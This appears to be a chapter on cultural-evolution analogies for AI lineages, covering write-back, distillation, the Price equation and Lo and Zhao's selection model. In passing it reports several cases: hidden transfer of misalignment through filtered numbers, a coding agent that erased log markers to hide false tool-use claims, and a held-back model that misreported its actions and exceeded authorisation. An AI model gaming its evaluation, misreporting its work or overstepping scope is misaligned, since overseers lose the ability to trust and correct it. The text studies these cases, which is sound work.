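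Hodgson later complained that Mesoudi had misread him as claiming that culture is strictly non-Lamarckian. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that behaviour can reshape habits, and consider the label "Lamarckian" misleading rather than wrong.

The argument works well against loose talk of Lamarckian inheritance. It has less force against the simpler claim that people learn things and teach them, and that biological evolution has no good equivalent. Calling this process infection doesn't make it rarer or slower. The label also doesn't determine whether selection is at work. A population can change because each member changes, as a school class grows taller, or because some types leave more descendants than others, and acquired traits can pass between generations in either case. The philosopher Buskes (2013) likewise concludes that Lamarckian inheritance does not stop cultural evolution from being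 essentially Darwinian. For AI, Hull's distinction raises the question of whether the acquired trait changed the weights from which the successor descends or the successor picked it up some other way.

### Frozen weights as a barrier

A chatbot's weights are the closest thing it has to a genotype, and the text a running copy writes is the closest thing to a phenotype. When lawyers talk to the chatbot Sweet, the program reads the weights but doesn't alter them, so they are the same after a million conversations as on the day of release. Sweet can follow an instruction for the rest of a conversation only because the program processes the whole conversation again for each new fragment of text. Information flows from weights to text and not back, which looks a lot like Weismann's barrier.

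A thought experiment can test the comparison. A laboratory gives one copy of Sweet to nurses and another to lawyers for a year, then fine-tunes each copy's weights to build a successor, using the same new data and settings for both. The two successors will be interchangeable, which is the result a barrier should produce. If the laboratory also adds each copy's saved conversations to its successor's training data, the successors will differ because of what their predecessors did at work.

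So the barrier exists while the assistant is in use, but the developer's training pipeline crosses it. Unlike the barrier in animals, which a blacksmith can't choose to remove from his own body, this one depends on the developer's decision. A laboratory could remove it by letting the weights change during use.

Training also does what Hodgson and Knudsen thought nature couldn't do. If Sweet stated its doubts in a conversation, training on that conversation can make such text more likely, even if nobody knows which weights produce the doubt. The result is still imprecise. As with the giraffe that got larger feet, some candidates in the previous section changed in the wrong way: they stopped flattering users but argued with those who were right.

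The pipeline can also filter out harmful acquired traits, the equivalent of injuries. Staff can drop conversations in which Sweet gave wrong advice or a user goaded it into abuse. The filter depends on their judgement, so a bad habit that they mistake for a good one will get through.

### Four routes from one system to the next

The simplest way for an AI system to pass on acquired traits is continued training from earlier weights. The next model starts from weights that contain whatever Sweet learned, so write-back looks complete. One could also compare training to the growth of an embryo and say that a model's life begins only on release, in which case Sweet acquired nothing and only finished developing. In a giraffe, birth separates development from later acquired traits, but a model has only a release date, which the laboratory can pick for commercial reasons. The changes are directed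 towards whatever the training score rewards, which may not be what users need.

Whether training on conversation logs counts as Lamarckian inheritance depends on the weights the training starts from. If the laboratory fine-tunes Sweet's own weights on Sweet's conversations and builds the successor from the result, the process meets Hodgson and Knudsen's strict definition. Behaviour during use changes the instructions behind it, and the offspring gets a copy of the changed instructions. If the laboratory instead trains a network with fresh random weights on the same conversations, the new model imitates Sweet as the apprentice imitated the cook, and Hull would call it infection. The fine-tuned successor also keeps most of what Sweet could do before, including its ability to write code, whereas the fresh network gets only what the conversations display.

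Logs also record what users asked for, but a successor trained on them can learn a habit without learning which requests called for it. For example, the lawyers wanted doubts stated first, and a successor that learned this habit too broadly might also list its reservations before writing a poem.

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs without access to its weights, which Blackmore would call copying the product rather than the instructions. This permits a transfer that has no equivalent in animals. A laboratory can prompt the teacher to be terse, collect its answers, and train the student on them without the prompt. A trait that the laboratory could have removed from the teacher by deleting the prompt is then part of the student's weights, and every later model built from those weights will start with it.

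Some AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, keep notes in a memory file that later instances read before they begin. The weights don't change, so this can count as write-back only if the file itself belongs to the hereditary material. There is a case for counting it, because two assistants with different prompts are different variants, and a file that every later instance reads functions much like a prompt. But then Hull's objection applies again, because an instance that adds a note is adding to the hereditary material directly. The file can also pass outside the lineage. If the customer switches to a rival's model, the new model reads the old model's notes.

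The agent records what it judges worth keeping, so its notes have some direction, but they can still be wrong. For example, a coding agent might write "ignore failures in this test, the network is unreliable" on a day when the network is down, and later instances may go on ignoring the test when the fault is in the code. On Planet Lamarck this would be an inherited injury. But a person can read the note and delete it, which is much harder to do with a habit spread over billions of weights.

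### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The account of distillation so far assumes that a student learns what the teacher's output shows. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues tested this assumption in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and found that it fails under a particular condition.

Researchers gave a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a prompt saying that it loved owls, and had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format. Then they fine-tuned a "student", another copy without the prompt, on 10,000 of those answers. When asked to name its favourite animal, the original model said "owl" about 12 per cent of the time, and the student did so more than 60 per cent of the time. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt showed no such increase.

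The researchers also tested a harmful trait, using a teacher that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of a set of open-ended questions. The original model gave none, and the comparison students stayed below 1 per cent.

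The trait generally did not pass between a teacher and student built from different base models, the general models that developers start from before fine-tuning. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, but they reportedly began training from the same initial weights. The preference also did not appear when the researchers put the number lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, so a memory file of numbers generated by an owl-preferring model would presumably not pass on the preference either.

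A mathematical argument helps explain how a student network can acquire its teacher's traits from unrelated data. If the two begin as copies of one network and the teacher's weights are then changed slightly, its outputs will differ slightly from the student's on almost any input, including inputs unrelated to the change. Training the student to match those outputs, on any subject, shifts its weights in a direction that brings it no further from the teacher's behaviour and generally brings it closer. If the networks started from different weights, matching the same outputs would shift the student's weights in an unrelated direction. The proof covers only a single very small training step, and real fine-tuning takes many, so it helps explain the result but does not guarantee it. In a supporting experiment with a small image classifier, a student trained only on its teacher's responses to random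 noise, and never on the outputs that identify digits, still recognised more than half of a set of handwritten digits.

Neither of Hull's categories quite covers this. The student isn't the teacher's offspring, since both descend from the same base model, yet whether the trait passes depends on how closely they are related. A trait visible in the text can spread to any model trained on that text, while a hidden one spreads among related models. Reading and filtering the training data is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks when a model trains on a close relative's output. How often this matters in commercial training is unclear, because the students in the experiments trained on one teacher's narrow output, and ordinary training data is far more mixed.

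### The digital DNA experiment

If AI developers can use write-back, its drawbacks matter. Shiju and colleagues studied them in a small artificial system with music as the phenotype. Their code used sixteen notes of four lengths each, giving 64 musical elements. Each element corresponded to four different "words" of four DNA letters, for 256 words in all. A computer could turn a DNA sequence into a tune and a tune back into DNA, whereas no organism turns its proteins back into DNA. The tune was the "Ode to Joy" from Beethoven's Ninth Symphony.

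Shiju and colleagues ran six versions of the system for 20 generations each, repeated this ten times, and introduced errors at different points. Silent errors, which swapped one DNA word for another with the same musical meaning, left no lasting trace because translating the music back into DNA picked one of the four words with that meaning at random. Errors that changed the music accumulated at about the same rate whether they arose in the DNA or in the tune. When errors arose in both in every generation, there were 40 errors after 20 generations instead of 20. They concluded that one-way inheritance is superior because it offers fewer opportunities for error, and that an early form of life with write-back would probably have died out.

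In a further experiment they used real sound. They played the tune through loudspeakers in a noisy room, recorded it, and repeated the process on each recording until they had five increasingly damaged versions. Volunteers voted for the one they liked best, or disliked least, and the researchers encoded the winner back into physical DNA to start the next round. One of the 13 volunteers withdrew, saying there was "no music" in such recordings. Over four rounds, the other 12 consistently chose the least damaged version.

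The experiment clearly shows that an extra copying step adds errors if the step is noisy. The doubling follows almost directly from the design, because the researchers put one error into each step. All six versions included write-back, so the figure for one-way inheritance is inferred from the version in which only the DNA changed. The experiment can't show whether the benefits of write-back outweigh the added errors, because nothing in it learned, and the acquired changes were background noise with no tendency to improve the tune. A laboratory that trains on conversations is trying to capture improvements, and would accept some noise to get them.

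Using music also made it unrealistically easy to turn a tune back into DNA, because each musical element can be looked up in a table. No such table links an AI system's behaviour to its weights. The volunteers also probably recognised the tune, one of the best-known melodies in Europe, which would favour the undamaged version.

The finding that different DNA sequences can encode the same tune carries over to AI, since two networks can behave alike with quite different weights. Distilling a model into a fresh network preserves its behaviour but not its particular weights, just as translating the music back into DNA lost the exact sequence. Copying the weights exactly keeps everything, including traits nobody has noticed. Hodgson argues that, in heredity generally, writing too many acquired changes back into the inherited material would swamp tested information with responses to accidents.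 Laboratories have some protection against this because, unlike organisms, they can keep old weights and return to them.

### Pre-training and the engineered giraffe

By a broader argument, almost every language model is Lamarckian from the start. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, calls pre-training, the first phase of training, which uses a huge collection of human text, analogous to Lamarckian inheritance. The text reflects people's common choices of words and word order, and training embeds these patterns in the model's structure. What people learned in their lifetimes becomes something like innate knowledge in the machine.

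The analogy rightly suggests how much human culture a model has before anyone fine-tunes it, but it fits only the loosest of the three claims. The people who wrote the text are not the model's earlier generation in any ordinary sense, and their own hereditary material did not change. By Hull's standard, the model acquired an enormous number of human ideas by contagion rather than inheritance. Developers also choose and filter the text, which changes the frequencies of those ideas.

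Estep adds that pre-training also "loosely" fits the Baldwin effect, in which animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive better, and selection then favours genes that make the behaviour easier to learn until it becomes close to instinct. This seems a poor match, because the Baldwin effect depends on selection among inherited differences and needs no write-back of learned traits, while pre-training on its own transfers traits directly, without competition between variants. Lo and Zhao likewise distinguish the Baldwin effect from evolutionary computer programs that pass learned improvements directly to their offspring.

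In *Artificial Life* (1990, published in a conference volume in 1991), Farmer and Belin forecast a more deliberate kind of Lamarckian evolution. They expected artificial organisms to emerge within fifty to a hundred years. People would design them at first, but the organisms would then reproduce and change. Because their reproduction would be at least partly under conscious control, it would have "a Lamarckian component", and evolution would become extremely fast. Their precedent was human culture, which had taken people to the moon in perhaps fifty thousand years.

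Their giraffe, unlike Lamarck's, sees that its offspring would benefit from longer necks and uses genetic engineering to provide them. They expected people to do this engineering at first, as car makers already revise the blueprints of cars. But the engineering giraffe may have had a short neck all its life. Its calves would then get a trait that it wanted but never acquired, so this is directed design without the inheritance of acquired traits, like the blunter assistant that the laboratory designed after complaints. A 2026 announcement about evolvable AI from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, lists inheriting "acquired" traits and improving by design as separate advantages.

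Farmer and Belin were right that the hereditary material of artificial systems would be stored in a computer, where people could read and change it. They also expected progress to depend on understanding, and they named the language of the genome as the main obstacle for living things. AI developers have largely avoided that obstacle, because training works even though they can't say what most of the weights do. This makes it easy to write acquired traits back into the weights, but the people who order the change are unsure what other traits they have added.

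## Separating selection from directed change

A laboratory can build most of its new assistants from the one that flatters most, because users like flattery, and then retrain each of them to flatter less, because its staff dislike it. Selection raises the average rate of flattery and retraining lowers it. Someone who compares only the averages before and after sees one small change and can't tell that two larger, opposing changes produced it. In 1970 George Price published an equation that can split such a change into the part due to selection and the part due to retraining.

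### The Price equation

Call the trait *z* and the fitness *w*, which in the running example are an assistant's rate of flattery and its number of successors. A bar over a letter stands for the average over all the parents, and Δ stands for a change from parents to offspring. The equation is then

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

The left side is the mean fitness multiplied by the change in the mean trait. The selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring, negative when they tend to have fewer, and zero when there is no such tendency. The last term is the transmission term, where E stands for an average over the parents. The quantity averaged is the offspring's trait value minus the parent's, with the result multiplied by the parent's number of offspring. The term is zero if offspring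 match their parents on average, even if individual copies differ in either direction.

Each parent contributes *w* offspring with the trait value *z* + Δ*z*, so the offspring's mean trait is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)) divided by *w̄*. Subtracting the parents' mean, *z̄*, and multiplying by *w̄* gives E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*). The first two terms are, by definition, the covariance of *w* and *z*.

Price's equation follows from definitions alone, so it can't be wrong, but it also can't predict anything. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, reports that critics have compared it to a footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that information. In his view, the equation's main use is to define selection in a way that holds for any population.

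Suppose Plain, Middling and Sweet now flatter at rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The laboratory builds one successor from Plain, one from Middling and two from Sweet, and retrains each successor to flatter at a rate 0.1 lower than its parent's. The mean rate among the parents is 0.4 and their mean fitness is 4/3.

The covariance is the average product of each assistant's deviations from the mean fitness and mean flattery. Plain is 1/3 below the mean in fitness and 0.2 below it in flattery. Middling is 1/3 below in fitness and exactly average in flattery. Sweet is 2/3 above in fitness and 0.2 above in flattery. The products are 0.067, 0 and 0.133, so the covariance is 0.067. Dividing it by the mean fitness gives selection's contribution, +0.05. The transmission term is 4/3 × −0.1, which becomes −0.10 after the same division. The mean should therefore fall by 0.05, from 0.4 to 0.35, which matches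 the average for the four successors, who flatter at rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5.

Brandon's example of the rich, the middling and the poor gives the same result. Wealth runs in families and the rich have more children, but the distribution of wealth doesn't change. If the three classes are scored 3, 2 and 1, the selection term is +1/3, because the rich average one and a half children each and the poor half a child. The transmission term is −1/3, because a third of the children belong to the class below their parents', so the two terms cancel.

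### The same trend from different causes

Biologists can often ignore the transmission term because it is usually zero in genetics. Daniel Nettle gives the reasons in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*: cells copy DNA faithfully, each of a parent's two gene copies has an equal chance of reaching a given egg or sperm, and mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. So when fish grow more streamlined over many generations, selection is the only plausible cause. But people who learn from one another forget things, fill gaps with something familiar, and change what they learned to suit their own purposes. These changes tend to go in consistent directions, which makes the transmission term hard to ignore in culture.

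Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five singers of the previous generation. The simulated trait was how unpredictable a song is. Predictable songs are easier to learn, so a drift towards them could look like good design.

In one version, singers of predictable songs attracted more learners, and the learners copied accurately. In another, learners chose their teachers at random, but their lapses of memory made each song slightly more regular. In a third, singers of difficult songs had more prestige and attracted more learners, but the learners simplified the songs so much that they became more predictable anyway. The graphs of average unpredictability look almost the same in all three versions, even though selection caused the decline in the first, played no part in the second, and worked against it in the third.

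The running example is like the third version. A chart showing that a company's models have become less flattering over five releases is compatible with selection for bluntness, with retraining alone, or with retraining against the preferences of the company's customers. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, similarly criticises a published claim of "selection in language evolution". The evidence was that regular past tenses had spread, which would also happen if individual speakers kept regularising verbs.

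Even with complete records, the selection term measures only the association between the trait and the number of successors, whatever its cause. If the laboratory favours Sweet for its computer code, the term is still positive for flattery. Luck also counts as selection if *w* is the actual number of successors an assistant had. Gardner deals with this by defining *w* as expected fitness, averaged over possible outcomes. A laboratory with three assistants and one history can only guess at that average.

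The transmission term can reflect changes in the environment as well as retraining, a point Mesoudi credits to F. J. Weissing. Suppose the trait is the share of users who prefer an assistant to its rivals. If the rivals improve, an exact copy of Sweet will score lower than Sweet did, and the transmission term will be negative even though nobody changed the weights. Measuring the rate of flattery on a fixed set of test conversations mostly avoids this problem.

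The transmission term can also include changes that nobody intended. *Culture without copying or selection* uses "convergent transformation" for changes that consistently go in one direction without necessarily making anything more useful. A training method might make every successor slightly more long-winded, though no one asked for it. That change would enter the transmission term just as the planned reduction in flattery does. The equation therefore separates selection from everything else, but separating design from side effects requires knowing what the laboratory intended.

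### Who counts as a parent

How much of a change counts as selection also depends on where a generation starts and ends. In the earlier example, the laboratory trained eight blunter candidates from Sweet, which flattered in 45 of 100 conversations, and kept one that flattered in 12. Suppose the three candidates most like Sweet average 45, the two argumentative candidates score 2 and 3, and the other three score 12 each. The eight candidates then average 22.

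If we count only released assistants, there is one parent and one offspring. With a single parent there is no variation, so the selection term is zero and transmission accounts for the whole fall of 33 points. If we also count the candidates as a generation, there are two steps. Training lowered the average from 45 to 22, a transmission effect of 23 points, and choosing one of the eight candidates lowered it from 22 to 12, a selection effect of 10. Both counts are correct, but people who want to show that AI develops by design will tend to choose the first, and those who want to show that it evolves will tend to choose the second.

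The philosopher Lewens (2024) argues in *Cultural selection* that culture also makes it hard, in many cases, to separate how productive a parent was from how closely its offspring resemble it. Price's method needs both numbers. Suppose the laboratory fine-tunes Middling's weights on Sweet's conversations and gets a single successor that flatters at a rate of 0.4. If Middling is the only parent, the successor matches it exactly, and the selection and transmission terms are both zero. If Middling and Sweet are equal parents, their average is 0.5, so selection contributed +0.1 and transmission −0.1. The mean stays at 0.4 in both cases.

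Nettle allows a descendant to have several parents, as his singers had, but he thinks the idea of ancestry stops being useful once a large share of the earlier generation has influenced everyone in the next. He also doubts that fitness means much when influence runs both ways, as when two colleagues keep revising each other's theory. This second objection doesn't apply to successive model releases, since a later model can't influence an earlier one. The first is more relevant to them, because a new model may learn from public text that dozens of earlier systems helped to write.

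The population matters too. Price's covariance can be split into a part between groups and a part within them, and Gardner describes this as one way to state the theory of group selection, in which groups with a helpful trait outgrow others. In a hypothetical example, two laboratories have two assistants each. The first has assistants that flatter at rates of 0.2 and 0.4, and it builds one successor, from the one that flatters less. The second has assistants that flatter at rates of 0.4 and 0.6, and it builds two successors from the one that flatters less and one from the other.

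Each laboratory favours its blunter assistant, which lowers the industry's average flattery by 0.05. But the more flattering laboratory builds three of the four successors, which raises it by 0.05. If the successors match their parents, the average stays at 0.4. Staff at both laboratories could truthfully report that they select against flattery, even though the market's preference for the more flattering laboratory would cancel the effect.

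### Guided variation and a test

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled the contrast between directed change and selection in their 1985 book, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, which gives separate chapters to guided variation and biased transmission. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) explain in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* that in guided variation, people learn a practice, improve it by trial and error or by thinking about it, and pass on the improved version to others, who copy without preferring one person's version to another's. If everyone improves the practice in the same direction, the population still converges quickly on the version that individuals favour.

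In the selection-like process, which Boyd and Richerson call direct bias, people adopt the practices they like best from those already in use, without altering them. Their choices change how common each practice is. Acerbi and Mesoudi count this as cultural selection, though they note that Boyd and Richerson have been reluctant to call it that.

Baby names are a fairly pure case of selection, since parents usually pick from an existing stock and copy the name exactly. The story of Cinderella is shaped more by change during retelling, because each teller rebuilds it from memory and is especially likely to keep the pumpkin coach. A firm that compares finished AI assistants and licenses one is selecting, as parents do with names. A laboratory that retrains an assistant before passing it on is closer to guided variation, except that the staff, not the assistant, decide what counts as an improvement.

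Direct bias depends on how much variation there is, unlike guided variation, and this difference provides a test. In Price's equation, the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit straight line relating fitness to the trait, so selection contributes nothing if every parent has the same trait value. In the running example, halving the spread while keeping the same slope, so that the three assistants flatter at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, would cut selection's contribution to a quarter, from 0.05 to 0.0125. Making all three flatter at 0.4 would cut it to zero. Retraining would still lower the average by 0.10 in each case.

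A laboratory could run this test on purpose by building a whole generation from exact copies of one assistant, treating the copies as it normally would, and seeing how much of the usual change still happens. Any change that remains can't be due to selection among the parents. The laboratory would also have to count the candidates it discarded along the way, or it would mistake selection among them for guided change.

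Records of past releases offer weaker evidence. A trend that fades as versions become more alike could come from selection, which slows as it uses up variation, or from guided change, which slows if each round of retraining removes a fixed share of the remaining flattery. Population size is a more promising clue. Mesoudi simulated people who copied the best available version of a trait with some probability, otherwise copied at random, and then modified what they had copied. Both selective copying and a consistent bias in the modifications drove the trait to its maximum, but selective copying worked better in larger populations. This makes sense because the best of a thousand versions is likely to beat the best of ten, while a bias that everyone shares doesn't require many people.

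Experiments can separate selection from directed change more cleanly. Nettle cites one in which people tended to choose more disgusting stories to read and to make the stories more disgusting when they retold them. In another kind of experiment, people form a chain in which each person learns a story or pattern from the previous person's reproduction. Selection is impossible because every participant has exactly one successor, yet orderly features such as grammatical regularity emerge within a few steps. Nettle concludes that transmission may account for much of the change in human culture. These laboratory tasks, often with simple materials, show that transmission alone can produce order, but not that it usually did.

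### Lo and Zhao's model

The Price equation describes change over a single generation after it has happened. Lo and Zhao ask how fast a population would adapt over many generations under selection alone, under selection with inherited learning, and under selection with both inherited learning and a search for improvements.

In their model, every individual in a generation takes one of two actions, *a* or *b*. The environment then favours the same action for everyone, *a* with probability *p* and otherwise *b*. Individuals who took the favoured action have *m* offspring each, and the rest have none. A lineage inherits a behaviour *f*, the probability of choosing *a*. A large lineage therefore grows by a factor of *mf* when the environment favours *a*, and by *m*(1 − *f*) when it favours *b*.

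Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the quantity to maximise is the average logarithm of these factors:

log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

This is largest when *f* equals *p*. If *a* succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the best lineage has 80 per cent of its members choose *a* and 20 per cent choose *b*. A lineage whose members all choose *a* would grow faster until the first time *b* succeeded, and then die out.

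The growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong *f* is its growth regret:

*R* = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Information theorists call this expression the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Near the best behaviour, regret grows roughly with the square of the error, so halving the error reduces the lost growth to about a quarter.

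Lo and Zhao then make one permanent change to the environment, from *p*_old to *p*_new. Suppose *p*_old = 0.5 and *p*_new = 0.8, and a small share of the population already has the new best behavior, *f* = 0.8, while the rest still have *f* = 0.5. The regret of the old lineage, which Lo and Zhao also write as Δ despite using that letter for something else, is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.193. With *m* = 2, the old lineage neither grows nor shrinks, because half its members have two offspring each in good and bad generations alike. The adapted lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 in good generations and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in bad ones. Over ten generations with eight good ones, it grows almost sevenfold.

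The population's average error is the old lineage's share of the population multiplied by that lineage's error, so it can fall through selection, which reduces the share, through learning, which reduces the error, or through both.

The version that Lo and Zhao call Darwinian has only selection. No lineage changes its behaviour, and the unadapted lineage loses ground to the adapted one. In the long run, the unadapted lineage's share is multiplied by e^−Δ, about 0.825, each generation. Regret depends on the square of the error, so it declines at a rate of 2Δ, or 0.385, a fall of about a third per generation. This result is their Theorem 1, which also covers the delay before the decline begins. If the adapted lineage starts out rare, it has to multiply for a long time before it affects the average, and Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. In this example, making the adapted lineage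 ten times rarer adds about 12 generations. If no one has the new behaviour at the start, the population never adapts.

In the Lamarckian version, the old lineage also learns, and its offspring inherit what it learned. This is the loosest of the three senses of "Lamarckian". Each generation closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best one. With λ = 0.1, *f* goes from 0.5 to 0.53, then to 0.557. By Theorem 2, regret declines at a long-run rate of −2 log(1 − λ), which is 0.211 for λ = 0.1 and 0.713 for λ = 0.3. The seed penalty disappears because even a population with no adapted members can learn the new behaviour.

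Selection still operates in this version, but it has no effect on the long-run rate of adaptation. As the old lineage learns, the adapted lineage loses its advantage, and their population shares stabilise. Selection alone would remove a fraction 1 − e^−Δ of the average error each generation, about 17.5 per cent here, while learning removes a fraction λ. Learning therefore gives the faster long-run rate only when λ is the larger of the two. With λ at 0.1, the population eventually adapts more slowly than it would with no learning, because the old lineage improves just enough to avoid replacement. In Lo and Zhao's numerical example with a smaller shift, from 0.4 to 0.6, reducing regret to one per cent of its initial level takes 223 generations with λ at 0.01, compared with 145 under selection alone.

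That result is relevant to directed change in general. By making small fixes in each release, a company may keep customers using a badly designed assistant that they would otherwise have left for a better one. The model shows only that this is possible, because its lineages compete on growth alone, whereas real customers also stay with a product out of habit.

The agent-directed version adds a search before learning, in which the old lineage generates *n* variants of its own behaviour. Each variant closes a random share of the gap to the best behaviour, between zero and a maximum ρ. An evaluator picks the variant closest to the best behaviour, and the lineage then learns from there as before. By Theorem 3, the long-run rate is the Lamarckian rate plus 2*G*, where *G* is the average logarithmic improvement from the best of the *n* variants. If a single variant can close the whole gap (ρ =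 1), *G* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which grows without limit but ever more slowly. If a variant can close at most half the gap, *G* never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however many variants there are. With λ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, one variant per generation raises the rate from 0.211 to 0.824.

Lo and Zhao also simulated the smaller shift, from 0.4 to 0.6, 200,000 times. In these simulations, one individual in 10,000 was adapted at the start, λ was 0.1 and ρ was 0.5. The table gives the average number of generations each version needed.

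| Regret left, as a share of the initial level | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The Darwinian population takes 125 generations to make the first nine-tenths of the improvement and only 35 more to cut what remains by a factor of 100, so most of its slowness comes from the seed penalty. A population that started with many adapted members would be much faster. By Theorem 4, the three versions rank in the same order as in the table for any strict enough target, provided that λ is above the threshold.

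In the column for one variant, there is nothing to choose between, so the evaluator has no influence. Yet one variant already saves about 16 of the 18 generations that ten variants save over plain learning at the one per cent level. Most of the gain comes from the assumption that every attempt moves towards the best behaviour, by a random amount. The search is therefore mostly additional guided variation, and selection among the variants adds a smaller gain. If some attempts made things worse, as when the laboratory's candidates started arguing with users who were right, the evaluator would matter more and a single attempt would be worth less.

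The agent in this model also controls less than the name suggests. It chooses how many variants to generate, but not their outcomes or the evaluator's standard. If variants cost nothing, it should generate as many as it can. If each has a cost, Lo and Zhao show that the best number is finite, and that it is larger when search costs less, learning is slower, and single attempts can go further. When a variant costs a twentieth as much as a round of learning and λ is 0.1, the best number is nine if ρ is 1 and three if ρ is 0.2. The agent therefore searches less on harder problems. The model assumes that neither learning nor search improves with practice, whereas a self-improving system might improve at both.

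### Searching towards the wrong target

So far the evaluator's target has been the best behaviour. Theorem 5 covers the case where the target is wrong and also guides the search and the learning. Suppose the best behaviour is still 0.8 but the evaluator's target is 0.7. The old lineage closes its gap to 0.7 at the same rate as it would have closed its gap to 0.8, but its true regret, measured against 0.8, falls only to about 0.026 and stays there.

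The searching lineage's regret has fallen from 0.193 to 0.026, which might satisfy a developer. But this improvement weakens selection, the only force that could remove the remaining regret. Selection still favours the adapted lineage at 0.8, but its advantage per generation has shrunk by the same amount. The population's true regret therefore declines in the long run at a rate of about 0.051, more than seven times slower than the 0.385 of selection alone. The adapted lineage needs about 90 generations to gain tenfold on its rival, compared with 12 before. If the evaluator aims at 0.79, it needs about 7,500. A bad enough target strengthens selection instead. If the evaluator aims at 0.3, the searching lineage ends up worse than it began, and the adapted lineage gains tenfold on it in four or five generations.

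Small errors in the evaluation are thus the ones that last, at least in this model. They may not matter much, because a lineage at 0.79 loses very little growth. In practice, though, the error might concern something rare and important that hardly affects growth, and selection would be a poor safeguard against that.

Lo and Zhao illustrate the theorem with an incident in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Agents sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool, and the evaluation detected this from markers in a log. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers. The incident fits the idea of a flawed evaluation, but it doesn't measure anything in the model. The agent found a loophole, while the lineages in Theorem 5 drift smoothly to a nearby target.

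Selection rescues the population only if a second lineage had the right behaviour from the start and never loses it. The model contains only two lineages, though Lo and Zhao expect the results to extend to more, and it has no mutation, so no individual can discover the right behaviour later. In AI, the second lineage would be a competitor whose models escaped the flawed evaluation. Such a competitor may not exist if laboratories share test suites, rating methods and training text, as they often do. In that case, the share of adapted individuals is zero, and the whole population settles permanently on the wrong target. The lack of mutation also makes the Darwinian version look weaker than Darwin's theory, which never required the best variant to exist before the environment changed.

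Lo and Zhao match each part of the model with something in AI development. A generation is a cycle of improvement, growth is performance, and λ is how well successors inherit learned improvements. They don't fit the model to data from any laboratory, and no one has estimated λ or ρ for a real lineage. A company with records of its candidates could try, but it would need to know how much of the remaining flattery each round of training removed and how much better the best candidate was than the average one.

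Its staff would then face a difficulty with the word "best". In the model, the best behaviour is whatever makes a lineage grow fastest. Lo and Zhao often treat this as the behaviour developers intend, but the two can differ for a commercial assistant. If users keep choosing assistants that agree with them, flattery makes a lineage grow, and the blunter target that the staff wrote into their evaluation is an error in the model. Selection would correct that error by replacing the blunt assistant with a flattering one.

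## Selection by laboratories, users and markets

Company staff, users and managers can each keep or drop an AI model, but they look at different things. Staff reject some versions before users see them. Users who enjoy flattery can then replace a blunt assistant with a flattering one, but only if a company offers them both. Managers later decide how long to keep the assistant running and whether to build anything on it.

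### Choices before release

A laboratory's internal evaluation mostly compares candidates with one another. In the earlier example, the staff trained eight blunter versions of Sweet and kept the one that flattered in 12 conversations out of 100. Managers then have to judge whether that version is good enough to release. The comparison always produces a winner, even if all the candidates meet the fixed standard for release or none of them do.

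OpenAI applied a standard of this kind in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to GPT-6 Astra planned for October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users about its work. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites the Wall Street Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and misreported its actions in some tests.

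The model did better than earlier ones on another measure, laziness, which is Jain's term for stopping work when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. This is plausible, since a model that has learned to keep working despite obstacles may also continue when it should ask for permission. If the two traits are linked, a laboratory that chose candidates only by how many tasks they finished would tend to pick the ones that overstep.

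The decision to delay Astra may not have depended only on the model's own traits. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI says the Astra decision was separate from the pause. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have released the model with the same test results in a quieter month. Godfrey-Smith's scale measures how far success depends on an individual's own features, and this uncertainty places the case further from the clear examples of natural selection.

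Beaumont called the model's release delayed, while others wrote that OpenAI had cancelled or scrapped it. Only a delayed model would still be a candidate for release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* adds that OpenAI hopes to build future GPT-6 models from the base model, the general model underlying the finished version. The base would then have descendants but the finished version would not, much as an animal passes on its genes through the cells that produce its eggs or sperm and not through the rest of its body.

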